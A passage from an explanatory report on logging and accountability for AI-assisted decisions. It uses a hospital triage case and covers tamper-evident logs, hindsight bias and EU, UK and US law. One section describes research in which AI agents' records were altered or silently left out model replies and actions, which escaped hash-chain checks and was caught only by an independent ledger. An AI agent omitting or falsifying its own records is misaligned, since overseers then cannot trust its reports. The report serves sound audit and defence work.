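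The SQL database standard has supported both kinds of time since 2011, so the technique doesn't require unusual software. But "entered at 02:55" means only that the hospital's computers had the result by then. The clinician may have learned of it much later or not at all.

Later explanations should be recorded the same way as later test results. If the clinician explains at 09:00 why she didn't wait for the blood test, her note should be a new entry with its own time, and the 02:14 entry should stay as it was. Brandes points out that a reader can't distinguish an accurate explanation written later from a rationalisation. American courts make a similar distinction when they review government agencies' decisions. Under a 2020 Supreme Court ruling that Brandes cites, an agency may later elaborate on the reason it originally gave, but may not supply a new one.

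### What to record about a contradicting result

The entry for the troponin result should allow someone to follow it from the laboratory to a person who could act on it.

| Field | In the triage case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Hospital laboratory, sample taken at 02:05 | How reliable the result is, and whether it concerns this patient |
| Arrival time | 02:55 | Whether anyone could have used it before the approval or the discharge |
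| Claim it contradicts | "Low risk", displayed at 02:12 | Which part of the advice it counts against |
| Who was notified | The clinician on duty, by a message to her inbox | Whether the hospital told someone who could act |
| Whether they opened the notice | Yes, at 06:40 | When that person could first have known |
| Whether the decision could still be reversed | Yes at 02:55, by phoning the patient; no longer from about 05:30 | Whether prompt action could have helped |

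With these values, the investigation would focus largely on the hospital. The result arrived in time, but it sat for three hours and 45 minutes in an inbox that the clinician had no reason to check while treating other patients. If she had opened the notice at 02:57 and done nothing, the result would count heavily against her.

Software can fill in most of the fields, but two need judgement. A raised troponin counts against "low risk" but not against the tool's statement that the patient's pulse was normal, so a person or a stated rule has to link the result to the right claim. As soon as the result arrives, someone should also record whether the discharge can still be reversed. After the heart attack, the hospital will have a motive to say it was already too late, and the patient's lawyer will have the opposite motive.

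### Corrected reports in hospitals

Radiology departments have long dealt with findings that change after someone has acted on them. At night, the radiologist on call often issues a preliminary report, and a colleague reviews the scan later. If they disagree, the department can issue an amended report with its own date and time and keep the original. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* compared 7,209 preliminary CT reports with a reference report on the same scan. The two differed in 16.9% of cases, including 6% where the difference was clinically important. If a hospital kept only the final reports, its records would misrepresent what the emergency doctor had to work with in those cases.

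The correction doesn't always reach the people who need it. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* found few clinically important errors in one teaching hospital's emergency department, but most affected patients had gone home before anyone told them. Few got sicker as a result, and the emergency doctors who followed up saw no lasting harm.

Laboratories have the same difficulty. The review *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* describes an analysis in which a laboratory corrected only 0.01% of its results, but documented informing the person responsible in just 58% of those cases. For the other 42%, nobody can now tell whether the laboratory failed to pass on the correction or only failed to record doing so. The review also describes a survey of potentially important results that, as in the triage case, came back after the patient's discharge.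 Doctors were unaware of 61.6% of them.

Even a documented notice doesn't show that anyone read the report. In *An Important and Often Ignored Turnaround Time in Radiology*, radiologists judged the findings on 29 scans serious enough to send an electronic notice or, in one case, to telephone. Clinicians read the report for only 17 of those scans. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to record the sending and the opening of a notice as separate events.

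### Why the outcome may not settle whether the advice was right

Adding the outcome to the record often doesn't show whether the recommendation was correct, because people see only what follows from the option someone chose. If a clinician keeps a patient in hospital and the patient does well, nobody finds out what would have happened at home. A court that holds a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known outcome they use to judge whether a prediction was right.

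Suppose the triage tool recommends discharge for 1,000 patients. Clinicians send 800 of them home, and 16 of those have a serious heart problem within 30 days. The hospital might report that the tool's advice to discharge is wrong 2% of the time. But the other 200 patients stayed in hospital, and no one knows how many of them would have had a serious heart problem at home. The tool's error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% (16 of 1,000), if none would have, to 21.6% (216 of 1,000), if all would have.

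The true error rate is probably above 2%, because clinicians tend to admit the patients who worry them. Tests on the ward can narrow the range. If 30 of the 200 admitted patients turned out to have heart damage, counting them as errors would raise the rate to 4.6%. Even that may be too low, because treatment may have prevented heart problems that would have revealed other errors. The supported uncertainty that a hospital records with each recommendation has the same weakness if the hospital calculated it only from patients whom clinicians sent home.

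The problem also makes cautious advice look better than it is. A bad recommendation to discharge comes to light when the patient has a heart attack at home, but a bad recommendation to stay in hospital rarely does, because a patient who didn't need to stay looks much like one whom the stay protected.

Even if people could see both outcomes, one bad result would not show that the decision was wrong, because good advice can still end badly.

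### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

Reviewers find it hard to keep to that principle once they know how the case ended. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, asked people to read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimate how likely each of four endings had been. People who did not learn the ending gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those whose account included a sentence saying that the British had won gave it about 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but their estimates still leaned towards the one they had read.

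Outcome bias affects how people judge the decision itself. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of decisions, including a doctor's choice to perform a heart operation that carried an 8% risk of death. The students rated a decision more highly when it turned out well than badly, even though the information available beforehand was identical. When asked, students generally said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

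A reviewer of the triage case would be subject to both biases. Knowing about the heart attack makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were at 02:14, and makes the same discharge look more careless. The biases also make a reckless discharge that ends well seem reasonable, though such a case may never be reviewed.

A record locked before the outcome can limit this in two ways. If the clinician wrote "4% risk" at 02:14, a reviewer has an estimate that hindsight could not have changed. The hospital can also reconstruct the file as it stood at 02:14 from the bitemporal record, without the troponin result or the heart attack, and ask reviewers to rate the decision from that. Fischhoff's second experiment suggests this would work better than giving reviewers the whole file and telling them to ignore the outcome.

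Reviewers who receive only cases that ended badly will probably guess that something went wrong. The hospital should mix in similar cases that ended well, and have reviewers commit to a rating before they see any later entries. Neither step helps much if the original record contains only "user approved".

### Making changes to the record detectable

All of this depends on nobody altering the 02:14 entry after the heart attack. The simplest protection is append-only storage, in which users can add entries but not change or remove them. An administrator with access to the underlying files can often bypass this, so engineers also use cryptography to make any change detectable.

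The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. Changing "02:14" to "02:41" produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct different data with the same one. A hash chain links entries by including the previous hash in each new calculation:

h₁ = H(recommendation displayed, 02:12)

h₂ = H(h₁, discharge approved, 02:14)

h₃ = H(h₂, troponin raised, 02:55)

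Altering the approval time would change h₂ and every hash after it. But whoever controls the log could alter the entry and recalculate those hashes. An outsider can detect this only with a copy of h₂ or a later hash saved before the change.

Trusted timestamps can provide that copy. The hospital sends a hash of the entry, without any patient data, to an independent timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. This shows that the entry existed by then, whereas a time the hospital writes in the record is, as Brandes notes, only another statement in it. A 02:11 stamp on the clinician's baseline judgement would show that she wrote it before the heart attack. The hospital has to get each entry stamped before the outcome is known. If it requested a stamp only once a day, at midnight, someone could rewrite the entry at 09:00 and have the new version stamped that night.

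In a simple chain, checking one entry against the latest hash means recalculating everything that came after it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. With eight entries, a program hashes each one, then combines the hashes in pairs to get four, then two, then a single root. To check that the fourth entry is in the log, an auditor needs:

1. the hash of the third entry, to combine with the hash of the fourth
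2. the hash that covers the first and second entries
3. the hash that covers the fifth to eighth entries

If the result matches the published root, the entry is in the log. These three hashes are called an inclusion proof, and a proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles in size. Ten million is between 2²³ and 2²⁴, so a log with that many records needs about 24 hashes per proof, or 768 bytes with a common type of 32-byte hash. The patient's lawyer could check that the patient's record was in the log without seeing anyone else's.

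*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs that use such trees to record the digital certificates websites use to identify themselves. The logs also provide consistency proofs, which show that a later version of a log contains everything in an earlier one. A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a third party that users have to trust. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, has several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it, which is a known defence against this.

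The independence of the log's keeper matters more here than the choice of technique. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log can reveal tampering, but if the organisation under examination runs the log, everyone still has to trust that organisation. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* adds that the protection covers only events logged before the keeper became dishonest, and that outsiders don't know when that was.

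### Entries that nobody made

An intact log can still be missing entries. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that the records of the party under examination can't establish that nothing was left out, however well it signs and seals them. AI agents are systems that take actions themselves, such as sending email, and the paper's example is a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The argument, which resembles Janssen's, goes as follows:

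1. The firm's team and its agent write their own log. They may leave out an email but never invent one.
2. Imagine a month in which a person approved every email, and a second month that is identical except for one extra, unapproved email that the agent didn't log.
3. The log is the same for both months. So are its signatures and hashes, because they cover only the entries that exist.
4. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict for both months. "Supported" would be wrong for the second, so the log alone can never support the claim.

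Zhao allows such a claim to be judged supported, contradicted or undecidable. A single email contradicts the claim if the agent definitely sent it and a complete, independently kept record of approvals contains none for it. Supporting the claim requires independent evidence covering every email. In one version of the worked case, the agent's log passes all its cryptographic checks and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Without another record, the finding for that email is "undecidable".

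Zhao's case is constructed for teaching and the paper doesn't test the method, but Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide experimental evidence in *Hearsay*. They modified a coding agent's software so that it left the AI model's reply out of its record in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. The software's hash chain over its own record passed verification in all 28 runs. In a larger test, comparing agents' records with a ledger kept outside the software exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

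Careful reading was much less effective. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, identified only 37% of the altered records in another set and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. Dai and colleagues had designed those alterations to be hard to spot, so readers might catch cruder ones more often.

Omissions also happen without intent to deceive. One widely used coding agent, run unmodified, rejected certain model replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. This affected 19 of 28 runs in one set. Each record looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had the second ledger.

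Builders of sealed logs acknowledge that these logs may be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as a non-goal. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) states that a valid signature doesn't show that the signed statement is true or includes every relevant fact, and that the paper's signed format doesn't prevent deletion.

The remedy for the hospital is a second log that the keeper of the first can't edit. Suppose the hospital claims that in March it notified a clinician of every raised troponin result for a patient who had already gone home. Its notification log, properly chained and timestamped, has 40 entries, but the laboratory's own system has 43 such results. Comparing the two reveals three results with no recorded notification, which couldn't have been found by inspecting the 40 entries alone. Each notification should also be checked against the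 laboratory's results, because one with no match may be false.

Numbering the messages also helps to show when one is missing. *HANSARD* (2026), another design for monitoring AI agents, numbers the messages in each channel separately, so a missing message leaves a gap between, say, 17 and 19. This works only for messages that pass through a monitored channel. If a technician had telephoned the ward at 02:50 to warn that the troponin looked high, neither the laboratory's system nor the notification log would have recorded the call. The telephone exchange might have logged it, but not what the technician said or whether it was the clinician who answered.

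## What the law requires organisations to record

The law partly determines whether a hospital keeps a screenshot, or a second log that would expose gaps in its first. In the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, the relevant rules are spread across laws on product safety, data protection, health software, employment and the control of government agencies. Each covers part of the record, but none of those discussed here expressly requires anyone to log what appeared on a decision-maker's screen.

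### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that usually qualify, including recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. That list would cover the triage tool if the hospital were in the EU. The Act calls the supplier the "provider".

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it once it is on the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database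 searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

For any other high-risk system, the provider decides what to log, as long as the logs serve the three purposes. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, interprets all three as applying to the system as a whole, and concludes that a provider could satisfy them without being able to tell which step determined a contested decision. The same reasoning applies to how recommendations are displayed, since a provider can monitor how often they turn out to be wrong without knowing whether they appeared in a green banner or a line of grey text.

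*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems work together, compliance requires logging more than inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors, because many failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what. It proposes also logging each transfer of authority, each point at which a person exercised oversight, and who was responsible for the final decision. These records would be useful to an investigator, but the wording of Article 12 is closer to Mahale's less strict reading.

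Compliance tools also concentrate on the system. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), an AI framework that looks for gaps in compliance, treats six log fields as mandatory: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. That is more than Article 12 requires for a triage tool, but a log with all six fields would still not show whether a discharge box was ticked. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a firm that set up logging to trace its calls to language models. The log identified the customer organisation behind each call but not the person overseeing the result, and recording that person could have conflicted with data privacy.

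A supplier could use its instructions to create a duty to log the display. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take appropriate measures to use a high-risk system in line with its instructions. If the triage tool's instructions required hospitals to save a screenshot with each approval, a hospital that ignored them would probably breach Article 26. But Article 12 doesn't oblige a supplier to include such an instruction.

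Annex IV of the Act requires the provider's technical documentation to include a basic description of the user interface. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a record of what appeared on screen, but the description covers the product in general, not what a particular clinician saw at a particular time. It may not even match the hospital's screens, because the hospital's own software often controls what they display.

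Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Mahale points out that the technical documentation, by contrast, must be kept for ten years. If the hospital kept its logs for only six months, it could delete those from 3 March in early September, but patients often have years to bring a claim. The duty covers only logs that the AI system generates automatically, so a display log from the hospital's patient record software would probably fall outside it.

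### Oversight and explanation

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output (which the article calls "automation bias"), particularly when it makes recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

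A hospital could meet all of these requirements without recording whether the clinician considered an override. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates Article 14 into practical checks, such as whether an operator can take control at any time and whether tamper-evident logs record the system's actions. The triage tool could pass both checks even if the discharge box was preselected and a manager criticised every override.

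Janssen argues that a log can technically meet the recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. Article 14 may therefore imply a fuller record than Article 12 requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends keeping evidence of the named reviewer, their authority, what triggers an intervention, whom they alert, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. In the triage case, this evidence would show who could have stopped the discharge, but not why they didn't.

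The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a higher standard in its TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when it tangibly improves outcomes. It rejects the assumptions that automation doesn't affect human judgement and that a decision stops being automated because a person supervises the system. Its recommendations include giving reviewers enough time, auditing, and checking samples of decisions.

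To show good oversight under those definitions, the hospital would need evidence that clinicians' involvement led to better decisions than the tool would have made alone. A list of approvals does not provide that evidence, which requires data on outcomes as well as overrides. The paper is a useful guide to what a deployer should measure, but it expressly offers no legal interpretation, so a hospital would not break the law merely by falling short of its definitions.

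Article 86 is the part of the AI Act that deals most directly with an AI system's influence on a decision. It covers decisions that deployers make using the output of most Annex III systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision.

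How much this requires depends on the meaning of "role". If a description of the procedure is enough, the hospital could reply that the tool recommended discharge and a clinician approved it. If "role" includes how much the recommendation contributed to the decision, the hospital would need evidence that its two log entries don't contain. Mahale thinks the right covers where the output entered the procedure and how much it influenced the decision, but not how the system produced the output. Article 86 doesn't specify any record that the deployer must base the explanation on.

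### When the EU duties apply

The EU postponed most of these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as certain medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the wording of those four articles.

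Mahale argues that Article 86 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. If so, people have a right to an explanation 16 months before anyone must keep the logs that could support one. The amended timetable leaves the date for Article 86 unchanged but postpones Article 6, which defines the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers. A deployer could therefore argue that the right does not yet apply to any system.

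Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. If a private hospital bought the triage tool in 2026 and the tool's design never changed significantly, the hospital might never have to keep these logs.

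The guidance scheduled under the Omnibus may not settle what a log should contain. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring systems already on the market by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules apply. A hospital could reasonably hope for more from technical standards. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

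For logging, however, the Commission has asked the European standards bodies only to cover all the elements of Article 12. Mahale calls this circular because Article 12 leaves most of the content open and the request refers back to it.

The main international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already gives it a 2026 edition number but lists the European version as a final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists European publication as planned for June 2027.

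A separate European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, entered public consultation on 28 May 2026 and is planned for publication in May 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. Either this standard or ISO/IEC 24970 could add detail about displays or human responses, but the published scope of ISO/IEC 24970 mentions neither topic.

### When a legal duty depends on influence

Some rules apply only if an AI system has enough influence on a decision. Article 6 of the AI Act lets a provider treat certain Annex III systems as not high-risk, for example because they only do preparatory work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of the decision, and that a system that does profiling is never exempt. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, so the triage tool probably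 would not be exempt.

The provider of a tool that does qualify must document its assessment before putting the tool on the market, when it may have no records of real use. A tool that only sorts files into "routine" and "complex" might seem harmless at that stage. If staff later approve nearly every "routine" file without reading it, the deployer's records could contradict the assessment.

The Court of Justice of the European Union made influence important in data protection law with its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

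Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, because the lender did. The Court disagreed, for cases where the lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract:

1. It gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include calculating a score.
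2. SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, so it met the requirement of solely automated processing.
3. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, so the score itself had a significant effect on the applicant.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation of the automated part from SCHUFA, and the lender usually wouldn't have the information to give one.

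The judgment doesn't specify how strong the reliance must be or how to measure it. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores, but its staff would refuse 60% of the same applicants without seeing the score. By Tian and Pearl's limits, the score was necessary for between 37% and 42% of the refusals. The score was therefore probably not decisive in a typical refusal, even though the bank refused almost all applicants with low scores.

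A court might still find that the bank drew strongly on the score, because a bank can rely on a score even if it could have reached the same result without it. The bank's overrides, the time its staff spent on files and the reasons they wrote would help to establish whether it did. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so a bank or credit agency that keeps no such evidence takes a risk.

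In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025, the Court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation would not be enough.

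The Court suggested that the company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell a customer that her score would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

To answer such a request accurately, an organisation needs the inputs and the model version it used at the time. It doesn't need a record of what the screen showed or what an employee thought. The counterfactual that the Court described shows what score the system would produce if the customer's data were different, so it doesn't show whether or how the score influenced an employee.

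### Meaningful human involvement

The UK has written a similar test into legislation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The government can make regulations that specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

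If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Act relaxed restrictions on most automated decisions but kept strict conditions for those that use sensitive information such as health data. Whether the hospital was allowed to use the triage tool as it did could therefore depend on the quality of the clinician's involvement.

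In its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the 2025 Act, the ICO says that to be involved in a decision, reviewers should actively check a recommendation instead of applying it routinely, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it. The ICO warns that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. It also recommends logging automated decisions along with any objections, requests for human intervention and resulting changes. After the Act passed, the ICO began preparing new guidance on automated decisions.

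Approval times are relevant to this test. A log like Cigna's would be strong evidence against meaningful involvement. A clinician who examined the patient, read the heart tracing and then approved would pass, even if the green banner had changed her mind. A person can therefore be meaningfully involved in a decision that the AI influenced.

California has a more detailed test in its consumer privacy regulations on automated decision-making. The state approved these in September 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including decisions about loans, housing and jobs, must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To show that it does not, a business must have a person who:

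- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

If the technology is covered, people have rights to notice, to an explanation on request and, with exceptions, to opt out, so a business has a motive to claim that its staff are involved. To prove the second condition, it would need evidence of what a reviewer opened and considered. Targets and penalties are relevant to the third condition, because a case manager who risks dismissal for departing from a prediction has little real authority to do so. The test does not itself require a log of what reviewers considered or of the targets and penalties they faced.

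### Feedback and employment records

The US rule closest to an influence record covers health software. To get federal certification under 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), patient record software must let clinicians give electronic feedback on certain decision support. Selected users must be able to export the feedback in a form a computer can process, including at least:

- the intervention, meaning the advice or alert
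- the action taken
- any feedback the user gave
- the user, date and location

This would be a clear improvement on recording only "user approved". A hospital could find out which alerts clinicians rejected and read any objections they entered. But the rule only requires software developers who seek certification to make feedback possible. It does not require clinicians to explain their decisions, and it does not cover how the recommendation was displayed or what the clinician thought before seeing it.

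The feedback requirement also leaves out predictive tools, which need it most. It covers "evidence-based" decision support, such as a reminder drawn from a clinical guideline. Predictive tools learn from data to produce an estimate or recommendation, as a triage model trained on past patients would. For these, the same regulation instead requires information about how the developer built and tested the tool. That information can help establish the supported uncertainty, but not what happened in a particular case.

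The rule's future is uncertain. In December 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed HTI-5, a large deregulation of its certification programme that would remove the requirements for "model cards", which describe how developers built and tested AI tools. The feedback requirement remains unless a final rule removes it. A hospital that plans to rely on this requirement should check the current regulation, and can require the same feedback fields in its supplier contract whether or not the rule changes.

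California's employment rules are stronger on retention. Since 1 October 2025, the state's anti-discrimination regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems, including their inputs and outputs, for four years, along with applications and other personnel records. An employer that used a tool to rank job applicants would have to keep the scores, and an investigator could compare them with the employer's choice of whom to interview.

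Four years is eight times the EU minimum, and long enough to cover many discrimination claims. But the rules don't specifically mention how the ranking was displayed. An applicant in 11th place might have been on a second page that the recruiter never opened, and the saved scores would not show this. Similarly, California's SB 524 requires police departments to keep the first AI draft of a report, but not a record of how it was displayed.

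### Reasons given at the time

The American rule that a government agency may not defend a decision with new reasons goes back to SEC v. Chenery (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had blocked part of a company's reorganisation, citing principles it said courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that the principles didn't support the decision, and refused to consider other justifications the agency offered during the case. The agency reconsidered, reached the same result for different reasons, and won in 1947.

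The rule gives agencies a good reason to write down their grounds before a dispute starts. Suppose a benefits officer rejects a claim after an AI system recommends doing so, and the only reason on file is "system recommendation". If the agency's lawyers later discover that the claimant's income was too high, they can't normally defend the rejection on that ground. The agency would have to make a new decision, which might be another rejection.

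The rule concerns stated reasons, not what caused the officer to act. If the officer had written "income above limit" and this was correct, a court would probably uphold the decision even if the officer had copied the reason from the screen without checking it. In United States v. Morgan (1941), the Supreme Court discouraged questioning officials about their mental processes. Courts usually allow such questioning only when there is strong evidence of bad faith or the record doesn't explain the decision.

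Department of Commerce v. New York (2019) was such an exception. The government said it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights law, but evidence from its internal discussions didn't fit that explanation. The Supreme Court called the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back. Records of an AI system's influence could reveal a similar mismatch, for example if an agency claimed to have assessed each claim individually but its logs showed staff approving 50 recommendations in ten seconds.

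The claimant might struggle to obtain those logs. A court reviews the material that was before the agency when it decided, and agencies often withhold internal advice as part of their deliberations. The claimant's access to an AI recommendation could therefore depend on whether it counts as evidence before the agency or as internal advice. The Chenery rule doesn't apply to private hospitals, banks or employers.

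### The record elements compared

In the table below, "required" means the rule names the element or clearly covers it. "Implied" means an organisation would probably need the element to prove it complied, and "absent" means neither applies. The AI Act column excludes remote biometric identification systems, and the health software column covers only evidence-based decision support.

| Record element | EU AI Act | Tests of reliance or involvement (SCHUFA, UK, California privacy) | Explanation under Dun & Bradstreet Austria | US health software feedback | California employment records | Reasons of US agencies |
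|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Implied | Implied | Implied | Required | Required | Implied |
| Screen, including displayed uncertainty | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Presentation strength, including targets and penalties | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Baseline judgement | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
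| Who decided, and when | Implied | Implied | Absent | Required | Absent | Implied |
| Final decision or override | Implied | Implied | Absent | Required | Required | Required |
| Decision-maker's reasons | Implied | Implied | Absent | Required if given | Absent | Required |
| Later contradicting evidence | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

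## Privacy, incentives and cost

A hospital that records more than the law requires has to justify the extra data. The 02:14 screenshot would show an investigator the green banner, but also the patient's symptoms and test results, and perhaps the names of other people waiting in the department. The interface log would show the clinician's cursor moving to "decline" and back, which is closer supervision than most employers attempt.

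### Whose information the record contains

The patient has strong reasons both for and against keeping a screenshot. It is a second copy of part of her notes, possibly on a server with weaker access controls than the patient record, but she may need it to challenge the discharge.

The clinician has a privacy interest in the record because it shows how she worked. Her manager could learn from it that she hesitated, scrolled past a warning or approved a recommendation in two seconds, none of which a paper form would show. The record can also capture third parties, such as another patient whose name is on the waiting list behind the triage window, or a colleague whose private message appears during recording. They gain nothing from the record and usually don't know it exists.

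An entry can concern more than one person. In Nowak (C-434/16), the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and accepted that they are also information about the examiner. By the same reasoning, the entry "home, see GP" is about both the patient and the clinician, so the hospital can't delete or disclose it for one without affecting the other.

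Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, identify three common principles of data protection law that apply to records like these. They warn that organisations may collect a great deal at first and plan to cut back later, which fits the principles badly. In the triage case, the hospital could apply them as follows:

- **Purpose limitation** means using records only for specific purposes. The hospital could state that display logs are for investigating incidents and testing the tool, which would rule out using them to rank clinicians by speed.
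- **Data minimisation** means recording only what those purposes need. The hospital could capture the triage window instead of the whole monitor, and log that the clinician opened the heart tracing without copying the tracing. It would then also need to log the position of other windows, in case one covered the banner.
- **Storage limitation** means keeping records only as long as necessary. The hospital could delete cursor movements after three months and keep the banner's wording for as long as the patient's notes.

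Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to erase their data. The exceptions include data that the organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. A hospital could probably refuse to erase the screenshot as long as the patient could still sue, but it would have a much weaker case for keeping the name of the man in the next cubicle.

Erasing data is difficult with the hash chains described earlier, because removing an entry leaves nothing to check its hash against. One solution is for the hospital to store each entry outside the chain, along with a long random number, and put only the hash of the two combined in the chain. If it later deletes the entry and the number, the remaining hashes still link up and show that an entry existed, but nobody can recover its contents by hashing likely guesses.

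Employment law adds further limits. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), an employer monitored messages that an engineer sent from an account he had set up for customer enquiries. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had not adequately protected the engineer's privacy, partly because they had not established whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance.

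A hospital could meet the Bărbulescu test for scroll logs by telling clinicians about them and explaining why a screenshot would not be enough. Eye tracking on every shift would be much harder to defend, though a short trial with volunteers might be acceptable.

### When a court stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

A duty to keep evidence can conflict with a promise to delete data. This happened when news publishers, including The New York Times, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. OpenAI normally erased chats from its systems within 30 days of a user deleting them.

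In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users wanted deletion and that many privacy laws provided for it. By May it still had not said it would set those chats aside. On 13 May Wang ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

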